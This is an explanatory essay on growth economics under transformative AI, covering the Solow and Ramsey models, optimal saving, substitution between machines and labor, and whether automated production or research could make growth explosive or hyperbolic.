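# Optimal saving and the possibility of ever-faster growth under transformative technology

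## Growth models and the rule for optimal saving

Economic growth is the rise over time in the amount of goods and services an economy produces. Economists study its causes with small mathematical models built from the stock of machines and buildings, the number of workers, the state of technology, and the share of output that people invest instead of consuming. Advances in artificial intelligence have raised the question of whether growth would speed up if machines could do the work that people now do, and by how much. An older question is how much a society or a household should save. The two questions are connected because saving pays for the machines, and because people who expect to be much richer later have different reasons to save today.

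### Two regularities

Income per person in the United States grew at a steady average of around 2% a year, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, according to *The Facts of Economic Growth*. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, has been roughly constant, with the rest going to the owners of capital. Economists call these regularities the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor, who identified them in the 1950s.

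Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, argue that sufficiently capable AI would break both. They define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. They also point out that steady growth is recent, and that a second acceleration would not be unprecedented because the world economy accelerated with the Industrial Revolution. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also considers an acceleration distinctly possible, though he expects the tasks that machines cannot yet do to slow it.

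### The Solow model

Most of the models in this debate descend from the one in Robert Solow's 1956 paper, *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*. It has two inputs, capital and labor. Capital (K) consists of produced inputs such as machines, buildings, chips and robots. Labor (L) is the number of workers. A production function, Y = F(K, L), gives the output Y that any combination of the two can produce. It has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output.

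People save a fixed fraction s of output, and what they save becomes new capital. Solow measured output after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out capital, so his s is a net saving rate. (Many later versions use gross output and a gross saving rate, and subtract depreciation separately.) If the labor force grows at rate n, and k stands for capital per worker and f(k) for output per worker, then

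dk/dt = s f(k) − n k.

The first term is the new capital per worker that saving provides. The second is the capital needed to give each new worker as much as existing workers have.

Capital has diminishing returns, so a worker's tenth machine adds much less to output than the first. In the common Cobb–Douglas form, Y = K^α L^(1−α), with α at about one-third, doubling output per worker takes eight times the capital per worker. Saving rises in proportion to output, while the investment needed to equip new workers rises in proportion to capital, so the second eventually catches up with the first. At that point k and output per worker stop rising, and total output grows only as fast as the labor force. A society that saves more ends up richer, but its growth later returns to its old rate. With α at one-third, doubling s eventually raises output per worker by about 41%.

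Better technology keeps income per person rising in this model. Let a factor A multiply output, so that Y = A K^α L^(1−α), and let A grow at rate g while the number of workers stays constant. In the long run, capital and output grow at the same rate x. Output growth equals technology growth plus α times capital growth, so x = g + αx, which gives x = g/(1−α). With α at one-third, technology that improves by 1.33% a year yields income growth of 2%. The additional growth comes from capital, which accumulates as rising output allows more investment.

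Economists often describe the same progress as labor-augmenting, meaning that each worker becomes able to do the work of more than one. Trammell and Korinek put its pace in the developed world at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. If all progress takes this form and the saving rate is constant, capital grows at the same rate as the effective amount of labor, and the labor share does not change. The model then reproduces both Kaldor facts but does not explain the technology itself.

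### How easily machines replace workers

How quickly the returns to capital diminish depends on how well machines can replace people. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this as the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital.

Suppose wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines. If σ is 0.5, firms use about 5% more machines per worker, and the wage bill grows relative to what firms pay for capital. If σ is 2, they use about 20% more machines per worker, and the wage bill shrinks relative to what they pay for capital. If σ is exactly 1, the rise in wages and the shift toward machines cancel out, so the labor share stays constant. This is the Cobb–Douglas case. Economists call labor and capital gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

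The long-run consequences appear when one input grows and the other does not. An example is the production function Y = [½K^p + ½L^p]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ, σ is constant, and capital (K) and labor (L) have equal weights. The economy starts with one unit of each input, so output is 1 and the labor share is 50%. Labor then stays fixed while capital grows.

| σ | Output, 10 times the capital | Labor share | Output, 100 times the capital | Labor share |
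|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 91% | 2.0 | 99% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 50% | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 24% | 30 | 9% |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 9% | 50.5 | 1% |

When σ is 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however much capital there is. Labor is then a bottleneck, an essential input that limits output because it is hard to expand, and nearly all income goes to workers. When σ is 2, output has no upper limit and the labor share falls toward zero. Trammell and Korinek take σ to be no higher than 1 today, which fits an economy where growth has required ever more productive labor.

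Solow's paper already included the possibility of growth from capital alone. In one of his worked examples, σ equals 2 and output per unit of capital never falls below a certain floor, however much capital there is. Solow showed that if the saving rate times this floor exceeds the growth rate of the labor force, capital and output per worker rise without limit, even without technical progress. With a net saving rate of 10% and a labor force growing 1% a year, each $100 of capital would have to yield more than $10 of output a year, even with almost no labor. Solow presented this as one configuration among several, but the case for growth driven by transformative AI rests on it or on something close to it.

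### Ideas as a source of growth

In Solow's model, A rises by assumption. The later explanation for its rise starts from a property of ideas that Paul Romer emphasized in 1990. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same one at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) illustrates this with office work. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. A firm that wants to double its output can build a second factory with its own machines and workers, and reuse the old blueprints. Since doubling the physical inputs is enough to double output, any improvement in the blueprints raises output further. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people are looking for them.

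The usual equation for the search is

g_A ∝ A^(−β) L^λ,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Here A is the level of technology and g_A its growth rate. L is now the number of researchers, or the population if a fixed share of people do research. The exponent λ is the return to adding researchers at a given time. At λ = 1, twice as many of them make progress twice as fast, while a lower value means that they partly duplicate one another's work or that some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve.

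For g_A to stay constant, the drag from A^(−β) has to offset the push from L^λ exactly. If L grows at rate n, that requires β g_A = λ n, or

g_A = λn/β.

With λ = 1 and β = 3, close to what Jones infers from aggregate American data, a research workforce growing 3% a year sustains technology growth of 1%. If the workforce stops growing, technology keeps improving but at an ever lower rate. Models with this property are called semi-endogenous growth models. Rival "fully endogenous" models set β to zero, so that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth. In their simple form, these models fit the record poorly, because they imply that growth should have risen with the number of researchers. American productivity growth has been flat or declining since the 1930s, while the number of researchers has multiplied.

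The equation also gives some reason to doubt that growth would naturally settle at 2%. By Jones's accounting, population growth explains only about a fifth of American growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from more schooling, a better match of people to jobs and a rising share of people in research, none of which can increase forever. So growth slows in the semi-endogenous baseline, which assumes no transformative technology.

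The human population grows slowly, for reasons that have little to do with research. If machines could do the research, capital would take the place of L. Capital grows with output, and output grows with A, so increases in A would lead to more research. The kind of growth this loop can produce depends on how strong it is.

### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant rate. At 3% a year, output doubles about every 23 years. Growth accelerates when the rate keeps rising, and the acceleration can be mild or severe.

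In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows at a constant percentage rate. Output soon becomes enormous but remains finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek obtain this pattern when machines can fully replace workers and also improve at a steady rate.

Hyperbolic growth is faster still, because the growth rate feeds on the level of output. Suppose that it is proportional to output raised to some positive power ε:

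g = g₀ (Y/Y₀)^ε,

where g₀ and Y₀ are the starting values. To find where this leads, define x = (Y/Y₀)^(−ε), which starts at 1 and shrinks as output rises. The growth rate is then g₀/x. Because x is output raised to the power −ε, its own growth rate is −ε times that of output, so

dx/dt = −ε × (g₀/x) × x = −ε g₀.

The right-hand side is a constant. So x falls in a straight line, x = 1 − ε g₀ t, and hits zero at the date

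T = 1/(ε g₀).

Output equals Y₀ x^(−1/ε), which becomes infinite when x reaches zero, a point called a singularity. With initial growth of 3%, the singularity arrives after 67 years if ε = 0.5 and after 33 years if ε = 1. When ε = 1, each doubling of output doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes about 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2, and infinitely many fit into 33 years.

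No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the equation has to fail at some point before T. The formula is still useful for gauging how soon that failure would have to occur.

The next table shows output, as a multiple of its starting level, for three economies that all begin with growth of 3% a year. In the double-exponential one, the growth rate rises by 3% a year (from 3% to 3.09%, and so on). The hyperbolic one has ε = 1.

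| Years | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 33 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 100 |

After ten years the two accelerating economies are almost indistinguishable, and the exponential one is only about 6% behind. It would be hard to tell from a decade of data which path an economy was on.

Explosive growth here means output growth above 30% a year, whether or not the growth rate is rising. The hyperbolic economy in the table reaches that threshold in year 30, but an economy growing exponentially at a constant 35% would also be explosive. In this family of equations, growth is exponential only if ε is exactly zero. If ε is negative, the growth rate falls toward zero.

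### Ramsey's question

All of this takes the saving rate as given. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He imagined a community that lives forever, with a constant population, unchanging tastes, and no wars or earthquakes to destroy its savings. Saving reduces the community's enjoyment now and increases it later. The task is to choose the path of saving that gives the greatest total wellbeing over all time.

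Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to count wellbeing for less merely because it comes later, and he refused to do so. Without this discounting, the sum of wellbeing over an endless future can be infinite on many paths, which leaves no way to rank them. He solved this by assuming an upper limit to wellbeing, which he named Bliss, and minimizing the total shortfall from it.

Ramsey credited John Maynard Keynes with a neat justification for this answer. Suppose the community saves z pounds a year and considers saving one pound less. It gains the enjoyment of one more pound of consumption. But it now needs an extra 1/z of a year to accumulate what it would have had, so it reaches Bliss that much later and loses 1/z of a year's worth of the gap between Bliss and its present wellbeing. Under the best plan the gain and the loss are equal, so the amount saved, times the value of an extra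 pound of consumption, equals the gap. The interest rate does not appear in this rule. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year would save about £300 of it, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

Later in the paper Ramsey allowed for discounting, and economists use that version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), the paper had no initial impact because it appeared just before the Great Depression, and economists were soon preoccupied with unemployment. Decades later they merged it with Solow's model. Groth (2016) explains in *The basic representative agent model* that two descriptions of what people want then replace Solow's fixed saving rate, and the share of income that people save can change over time.

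Time preference, ρ, is the rate at which people discount future wellbeing solely because it comes later. Consumption curvature, η, is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1%. With η = 2, someone who consumes twice as much gets a quarter of the benefit from one more unit. Parker (2019), in *Optimizing the Saving Decision in a Growth Model*, describes the two as opposing forces. People who cared only about having things soon would consume everything at once, while people who cared only about smoothness would consume the same amount every year.

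### The Keynes–Ramsey rule

The rule follows from asking whether a small change to the plan could improve it. Let r be the net return on capital, after depreciation, and let u′(c) be the value of an extra unit of consumption when consumption is c. Someone who gives up one unit now loses u′(c). Invested for a short time Δ, that unit becomes 1 + rΔ units. Each of those is worth u′ at the new level of consumption, discounted by the factor 1 − ρΔ because it comes later. If the later gain were larger than the loss, saving more would improve the plan, and if it were smaller, saving less would. On the best plan they are equal, so u′ must fall at the rate r − ρ.

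By the definition of η, u′ falls at η times the growth rate of consumption. Setting the two expressions equal gives

growth rate of consumption = (r − ρ)/η.

If r = 5%, ρ = 1% and η = 2, consumption should grow by (5% − 1%)/2 = 2% a year. Investing returns 5%, impatience offsets 1 point of that, and the other 4 points are just enough to compensate for an extra unit of consumption being worth 4% less to a person who is 2% richer. If r were below ρ, consumption should start high and fall. The rule can also be rearranged as r = ρ + η × growth, which gives the return that would make people content with consumption growing at a given rate.

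The name "Keynes–Ramsey" can mislead because its usage varies. In *Solutions and Phase Portraits of Endogenous Growth Models with Optimal Saving*, Jensen and Lehmijoki (2013) use it only for the argument about Bliss and call the condition on u′ Ramsey's rule. Most textbooks, including Groth's, now use "Keynes–Ramsey" for the formula with consumption growth.

The result depends heavily on ρ and η, and economists have disagreed about both. For the same 5% return, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the rule with values that three economists chose in studies of climate change. William Cline's values (ρ = 0, η = 1.5) imply consumption growth of 3.3% a year, William Nordhaus's (ρ = 3%, η = 1) imply 2%, and Nicholas Stern's (ρ = 0.1%, η = 1) imply 4.9%. Part of the disagreement is ethical. Philosophers have mostly sided with Ramsey against discounting, while economists have mostly favored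 it. Peter Diamond strengthened the economists' case in 1965 by publishing a proof that no continuous numerical ranking of endless futures can both treat all generations equally and always rank a future higher when some generation gains and none loses. Even an impartial observer can accept a positive ρ to account for the chance that society will not survive to enjoy what it saved.

The rule determines how fast consumption should grow, but not the level at which it should start. A family could follow the rule from a starting level so high that its wealth runs out, or so low that it accumulates wealth it never uses. The best starting level is the highest one that the family's resources can support forever. This is why a higher return on capital does not necessarily raise the saving rate. It gives people a reason to save more, because waiting is better rewarded, but also a reason to save less,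 because any given amount saved makes them richer later. Trammell and Korinek note that when automation raises the interest rate, the saving rate may rise or fall.

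## The case that self-replicating machines speed up growth

Labor is the one major input that an economy cannot expand by investing. People can turn part of this year's output into next year's machines and buildings, but not into next year's workers, so the machines eventually run short of people to operate them. Some economists argue that automating production would be enough to remove this limit. If machines could do all the production work, including making more machines, saving alone would keep output growing. Growth would speed up even if humans still did all the research. Trammell and Korinek reach this conclusion under almost any standard assumptions.

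### Machines that build machines

The simplest version treats machines and workers as perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL.

Here B is what one worker produces in a year, and A is what one unit of capital produces. Output and capital are in the same units, so A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people invest a gross fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, then

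dK/dt = s(AK + BL) − δK.

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, sA − δ + sBL/K. The number of workers stays constant, so the last term shrinks toward zero as capital accumulates. Capital and output end up growing at rate sA − δ without any improvement in technology. Economists call this an AK model.

Suppose A = 1, so $100 of machines yields $100 of output a year. People invest 20% of output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The economy starts with 100 units of capital and a workforce that produces 100 units, so output is 200. In the first year, people invest 40 units and 5 units of the existing capital wear out, which leaves 135 units of capital and raises output to 235 the next year. The table continues the calculation and adds a second economy, in which A rises by 5% a year.

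| Year | Output, A fixed | Growth | Labor share | Output, A rising | Growth | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | – | 50% | 200 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 235 | 17.5% | 43% | 242 | 20.9% | 41% |
| 2 | 275 | 17.1% | 36% | 295 | 21.9% | 34% |
| 3 | 322 | 16.8% | 31% | 362 | 23.0% | 28% |
| 4 | 375 | 16.6% | 27% | 450 | 24.1% | 22% |
| 5 | 436 | 16.3% | 23% | 564 | 25.3% | 18% |
| 10 | 911 | 15.6% | 11% | 2,044 | 32.3% | 5% |
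| 20 | 3,786 | 15.2% | 3% | 71,345 | 52.8% | 0.1% |

With A fixed, growth falls toward 20% × 1 − 5% = 15%. It starts a little higher because saving out of wages also pays for machines, but this matters less as capital grows. With A rising, growth climbs every year and passes 30% in year 9. This is double-exponential growth, because A sets the growth rate and A grows exponentially. After 20 years, output is about 357 times its starting level, compared with 19 times when A is fixed.

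Growth is fast here because A is high, and perfect substitution alone does not guarantee that.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts American capital in 2019 at about $70 trillion and output at about $20 trillion, or about $29 of output for each $100 of capital. Workers contributed most of that output. If machines without workers yielded only $29 per $100 of capital, then with 20% of output saved and 5% of capital wearing out each year, growth would be 20% × 0.29 − 5%, or less than 1% a year. If machines can substitute perfectly for workers, growth can continue without more workers, but fast growth also requires machines that replace people cheaply.

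### Imperfect substitutes and workers' pay

Capital accumulation alone can sustain growth even if machines are imperfect substitutes for labor. With σ = 2 and equal weights on the two inputs, output per unit of capital falls as capital accumulates, but never below 0.25A, the floor in Solow's example. Long-run growth is then 0.25sA − δ, so machines have to be four times as productive to give the same growth as perfect substitutes. Any constant σ above 1 gives a positive floor. When σ is 1 or less, the floor is zero, and growth from capital alone dies out.

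Gross substitution also changes which inventions are most profitable. When labor limits output, better machines add little, so firms profit more from making workers productive. Once capital earns nearly all income, firms profit more from improving machines. In year 20 of the fixed-A economy, making every machine 1% more productive would raise output by about 0.97%, while making every worker 1% more productive would raise it by about 0.03%. If the two improvements cost the same, firms will work on the machines. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect A to rise, which turns exponential growth into double-exponential growth.

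The labor share falls toward zero in all these cases, but wages need not fall. Under perfect substitution a worker earns B, so total wages in the table stay at 100 while output multiplies. With σ = 2, workers still complement machines a little, so a hundredfold increase in capital raises wages about 5.5 times. But wages can fall if better robots draw investment away from the equipment that people use at work.

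### Automating only the machines

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, ask what it takes for robots to reproduce themselves. In their model, every industry, including the one that makes robots, combines machinery with tasks that either people or robots can do.

In the worked example, σ between machinery and tasks in robot making is 0.5, so one unit of task work can yield at most two units of robot services, however much machinery the industry has. If a robot does ν times as much task work as a person, one robot in the factory yields at most 2ν robots' worth of services. When ν is above one-half, robots can more than replace what their own production uses up. Output then grows without limit, even without technical progress, provided some households are patient enough to keep saving. When ν is one-half or less, the robot industry never starts,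 growth ends, and workers keep half of all income.

If the self-replication condition holds, growth continues in Ray and Mookherjee's model even when machinery and tasks are poor substitutes in every industry, because robots replace people within the tasks. This result answers the objection that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) appears to be no higher than 1 today. Ray and Mookherjee also show that all wages can rise without limit even as the labor share goes to zero, if in some occupations the last human workers become ever more valuable relative to robots.

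Their growth result does not need every industry to be automatable. It needs one essential capital good, and the robots that go into making it, to meet the conditions. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with an economy in which machines alone make capital goods, while consumption goods still need workers:

C = [(1 − s)K]^α L^(1−α).

If capital grows at 15% a year and α is one-third, consumption grows at 5%, and workers keep receiving two-thirds of what people spend on consumption goods. This depends on σ being exactly 1 in the industries that make those goods. If σ is lower, the shortage of workers limits consumption no matter how many machines there are, so the economy could build machines very quickly while living standards barely improved.

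### Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates

In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu, researchers at Epoch AI, tried to work out how cheap AI would have to be for explosive growth. Their calculation assumes no technical progress. Output is Cobb–Douglas, with an exponent of 0.7 on labor and 0.3 on other capital, and investment can now add AI workers at a cost of c dollars each. In the long run the best split puts 70% of investment into AI workers. Fitting the model to American data gives

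growth ≈ 1,262 × s / c^0.7,

before depreciation. Growth reaches 30% a year if c is no more than s^(10/7) × $150,000.

To estimate c, they combined chip prices at the time with a best guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. That gave about $15,000 per AI worker, so a saving rate of 20%, in line with Western experience, would be enough. In the AK model, this means A is about 1.5.

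The result is sensitive to c. At the same saving rate, growth is 13% if an AI worker costs $50,000 and 6% if one costs $150,000. The $15,000 covers computing but not a body, and Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the formula would give growth of about 7%. But Erdil and Besiroglu also expected computing prices to halve every two and a half years, which would cut them to a tenth in a little over eight years.

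The headline threshold also understates the importance of depreciation. Their price estimate assumes that a chip runs for three years, so about a third of the stock would wear out each year. They calculate that depreciation of around 30% would double the necessary saving rate to 40%, a level that some East Asian countries have reached. In their model, an investment delay of about three years would also cut growth from 30% to roughly 19%, which is too slow to meet their definition of explosive growth but still far faster than any rich country has sustained.

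They gave two further arguments. The first adds research to the loop. If the return to research effort is 0.32, as estimates for the United States suggest, growth is hyperbolic whenever the exponents on all producible inputs sum to more than 0.68. The second is that even partial automation could cause a large one-time jump in output. If AI did 90% of tasks at negligible cost and σ between tasks were 0.5, output could rise a hundredfold. Spread over less than about 18 years, that increase would average more than 30% a year. But the calculation assumes practically unlimited input on the automated tasks, and they estimated that the world's computers at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

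Erdil and Besiroglu weighed the case for explosive growth against nine objections, including regulation, scarce natural resources, slow automation and unreliable AI. They rated five as "unlikely" to block explosive growth (10–33%) and four as "very unlikely" (1–10%). If the objections were independent and each had the midpoint probability of its range, there would be only about a 24% chance that none of them blocked explosive growth. But Erdil and Besiroglu argued that the objections are correlated, since very capable AI would help overcome many obstacles at once. They concluded that explosive growth this century was about as likely as not, given AI that could do nearly all work.

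### Later additions

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an "industrial explosion" that begins gradually, because people have to help build the first general-purpose robots, and accelerates only once robots can take over that work.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that machines may be technically able to replicate before they earn enough to pay for it. Until then, further automation depends partly on the savings of the workers it displaces, so rapid automation can undermine its own funding. They define "automation breakaway" as the point at which saving from capital and artificial-labor income covers the investment that continued automation needs. In the fixed-A economy above, saving out of wages funds half of investment at the start and about 11% in year 10.

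Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, add data as an input. Each task the economy performs generates data that makes capital better at that task, but with diminishing returns. If capital's productivity is proportional to D^η, where D is the stock of data and η = 0.2, doubling the data raises productivity by only about 15%.

With a fixed capital stock, this process is slow. When tasks are not too easy to substitute for one another, the share left to people eventually falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)). With η = 0.2, halving that share takes 15 times as long as the time already elapsed.

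The outcome changes completely when capital can grow. A simplified case shows why. Suppose machines already do everything, so Y = D^η K. Each unit of output adds one unit of data and s units of capital. Ignoring depreciation, data and capital therefore grow in proportion, and

dD/dt = Y ∝ D^(1+η).

Doubling both inputs multiplies output by about 2.3, so the growth rate rises as output rises. Growth is hyperbolic for any η above zero. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output can become unbounded in finite time in a fuller model that includes depreciation and lets households choose how much to save. Their result holds even when tasks are gross complements, and long-run wages stagnate in their model.

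They assume that capital and labor are perfect substitutes within each task, so enough data can automate any task. They do not assume that the two are gross substitutes in the economy as a whole. They also assume that data never loses its value and that all producers share it freely. If more data eventually stopped improving the machines, A would level off and growth would return to the exponential rate sA − δ.

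### The knife-edge objection

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticizes such forecasts for depending on a "knife-edge" condition. If output is AK^α, where K is capital, steady exponential growth requires α to be exactly 1, and it would be a strange coincidence if the real economy had that value. If α is even slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually end growth from capital alone, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite in finite time.

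Proponents reply that α = 1 follows from constant returns to scale, which growth economists already assume. Capital alone has diminishing returns only because the number of workers is fixed. If investment can also produce substitutes for workers, it can double every input and so double output. Erdil and Besiroglu call this the replication argument. Critics who reject it have to name an essential input that investment cannot expand, and they usually name land or energy.

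Even if α is slightly below 1, growth can last a very long time. The next table uses the earlier saving and depreciation rates, an initial capital growth rate of 15%, and no technical progress.

| α | Capital growth after a 100-fold increase | Capital when growth stops, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | Never stops |
| 0.95 | 10.9% | About 1 trillion |
| 0.9 | 7.6% | About 1 million |
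| 0.8 | 3.0% | About 1,000 |
| 1/3 | Already stopped | 8 |

If α were slightly above one, at 1.01, growth would lead to a singularity, but only after more than 500 years. So the objection is right about the infinite future but much weaker about the next few decades. Technical progress weakens it further. By the formula g/(1−α), where g is the rate at which technology improves, technical progress of 1.33% a year supports growth of 2% when α is one-third and about 27% when α is 0.95.

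A stronger objection in the Foundation for American Innovation post is that robots add to output without adding customers. Doubling an economy's workers and factories doubles its output of the same goods, but if the added workers are robots, each person has to find a use for twice as much. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that there is some truth in this, but reply that most people could consume far more without any new technology, since raising average living standards to those of the richest residents would multiply most countries' output many times over. Still, they expect explosive growth to be significantly harder to reach if automation does not also speed up research.

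## The case that automated research makes growth hyperbolic

In the simplest models of self-replicating machines, technology improves at a steady pace or not at all. Progress could speed up if machines also did the research, because better technology would then make more research possible. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that this loop can make output infinite in finite time. Whether it does depends mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

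### Automating research alone

Suppose that making goods still takes people, and that capital and labor remain gross complements. In the long run, output is then roughly proportional to AL, where L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology that makes each of them productive. When people do the research, technology follows the earlier equation, g_A ∝ A^(−β) L^λ. If capital takes over the research, this becomes

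g_A ∝ A^(−β) K^λ.

With a steady saving rate, capital grows in line with output, so K is proportional to AL. Substituting gives

g_A ∝ A^(−β) (AL)^λ = A^(λ−β) L^λ.

The exponent on A is now λ − β instead of −β. Each advance still makes the next one harder to find, but it also pays for more machines to do the research. With a constant population, growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slows over time if λ is less than β. For example, if λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then ε in the earlier formula for hyperbolic growth is 0.5.

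The available estimates for the whole economy do not meet this condition. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with its results across industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, effort was rising substantially while progress per researcher was falling sharply. They estimate that λ/β is about one-third for the American economy. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone would not sustain even exponential growth if the population stayed constant.

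If the population grows at rate n, the earlier condition for steady growth becomes (β − λ) g_A = λn, so

g_A = λn/(β − λ),

compared with λn/β when people do the research. With λ = 1 and β = 3, automation raises long-run technology growth from a third of population growth to a half. If the population grows 1% a year, technology improves by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

Growth could still be fast during the transition to that modest rate. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The world has about the same number of human researchers, and this computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. At that pace, it would grow 64-fold in five years. With λ/β at one-third, a thousandfold increase in research effort would eventually make technology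 ten times as good as it would otherwise have been. If that improvement took 20 years, it would add about 12 percentage points to annual growth.

Trammell and Korinek also point out that such a burst might not be temporary in practice. Machines that can do all production work seem possible in principle, and faster research would bring them sooner. Self-replicating capital could then drive growth before the research boom faded.

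### Automating part of everything

The condition is easier to meet when machines also do some of the production. Take a Cobb–Douglas economy with a fixed population, in which capital has exponent α in production and ξ in research:

Y ∝ A K^α and g_A ∝ A^(−β) K^ξ.

One can read α and ξ as the shares of tasks that machines perform in each sector. Capital again grows in line with output, so K ∝ A K^α, and solving for K gives K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the research equation gives

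g_A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β).

Growth is hyperbolic if ξ/(1−α) exceeds β. The factor 1/(1−α) is the multiplier from capital accumulation in the Solow model, and it grows as machines take over more of production.

| β | Share of production that machines must do, if they do all research | If they do half of research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | Anything above 0 |
| 1 | Anything above 0 | More than 50% |
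| 1.67 | More than 40% | More than 70% |
| 3 | More than 67% | More than 83% |

At β = 3, capital's exponent in production would have to double from today's one-third even if machines did all the research.

Aghion and colleagues use this Cobb–Douglas case to argue that a singularity might not require full automation. One step in their original proof was wrong, but Philip Trammell proved the same result correctly. In their example, automating half the tasks in production and half in research is enough for a singularity with standard technology. However, they set β at 0.5, a sixth of the value for the American economy.

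When machines can do all production, α is 1 and the multiplier has no upper limit. Growth is then hyperbolic if machines do any fixed share of research, whatever the value of β. Research automation strengthens the case from self-replicating machines mainly by turning their exponential or double-exponential growth into hyperbolic growth. Natural resources weaken the result only slightly in Trammell and Korinek's version. They put the resource share of income below 5%, so α could still reach 0.95 and the multiplier 20. At β = 3, machines would then need to do just over 15% of research.

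All of this assumes that tasks are neither complements nor substitutes. If they are complements, the tasks left to people hold back the total much more.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The ratio λ/β is the number of times technology doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain it without equations in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* If the ratio is above 1 and better technology supplies the researchers, each doubling of total research more than doubles the capacity for further research.

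Semiconductors have by far the highest λ/β ratio in this literature, although they are also Bloom and colleagues' best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. Sustaining Moore's Law, the regular doubling of chip density, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That increase is a little over four doublings, and chips have improved so much over the same period that Trammell and Korinek put λ/β at about 5. At that ratio, four doublings of research would yield about 20 doublings of chip performance, or a millionfold improvement. An industry's research productivity can therefore fall steeply while its returns to research remain high enough for hyperbolic growth.

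The figure of 5 is based on the assumption that the chip industry's progress came from its own researchers. If the industry also benefited from advances in chemistry, optics or software, the returns to its own research are lower.

One-third may be too low for the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of the population went into research. A headcount then overstates the growth in research effort and understates what each unit of effort achieved. After correcting for this, Ekerdt and Wu estimate λ/β at about 3/5. An AI company could avoid the decline in ability by running many copies of its best model. At 3/5, automating research alone would raise long-run technology growth from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth. This is a much larger increase than at one-third, but growth would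 still not be hyperbolic.

Estimates from human research may also be a poor guide to research by machines. Human researchers have separate brains and exchange information slowly, while additional computing can go into one larger system, which could raise λ. An AI might also consider combinations of ideas too large for a person to hold in mind, which could lower β. However, Aghion and colleagues distinguish the limits of researchers from the limits of the subject. AI may be better at finding ideas, but it does not increase the number of ideas there are to find.

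### The software loop

Software has the shortest loop because a better program can run on chips that already exist. If an AI company halves the computing that a virtual researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. With a fixed stock of chips, and AI doing all the research, research input is proportional to the efficiency of the software, S. The growth of S then obeys

g_S ∝ S^(λ−β),

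so progress accelerates if λ/β for software research is above 1. No new factories are necessary, and neither is any rise in national output. The next table shows what different ratios would mean if λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| λ/β | Length of the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 years | 25 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.07 | 0.96 years | 8.2 years |
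| 1.2 | 0.89 years | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 years | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. A ratio just above 1 is enough to produce a singularity in the equation, but growth stays close to exponential for a long time. With a ratio of 2, the change is far more abrupt.

The simplest way to estimate the ratio is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who found that the computing needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than efficiency, which puts the ratio above 1.

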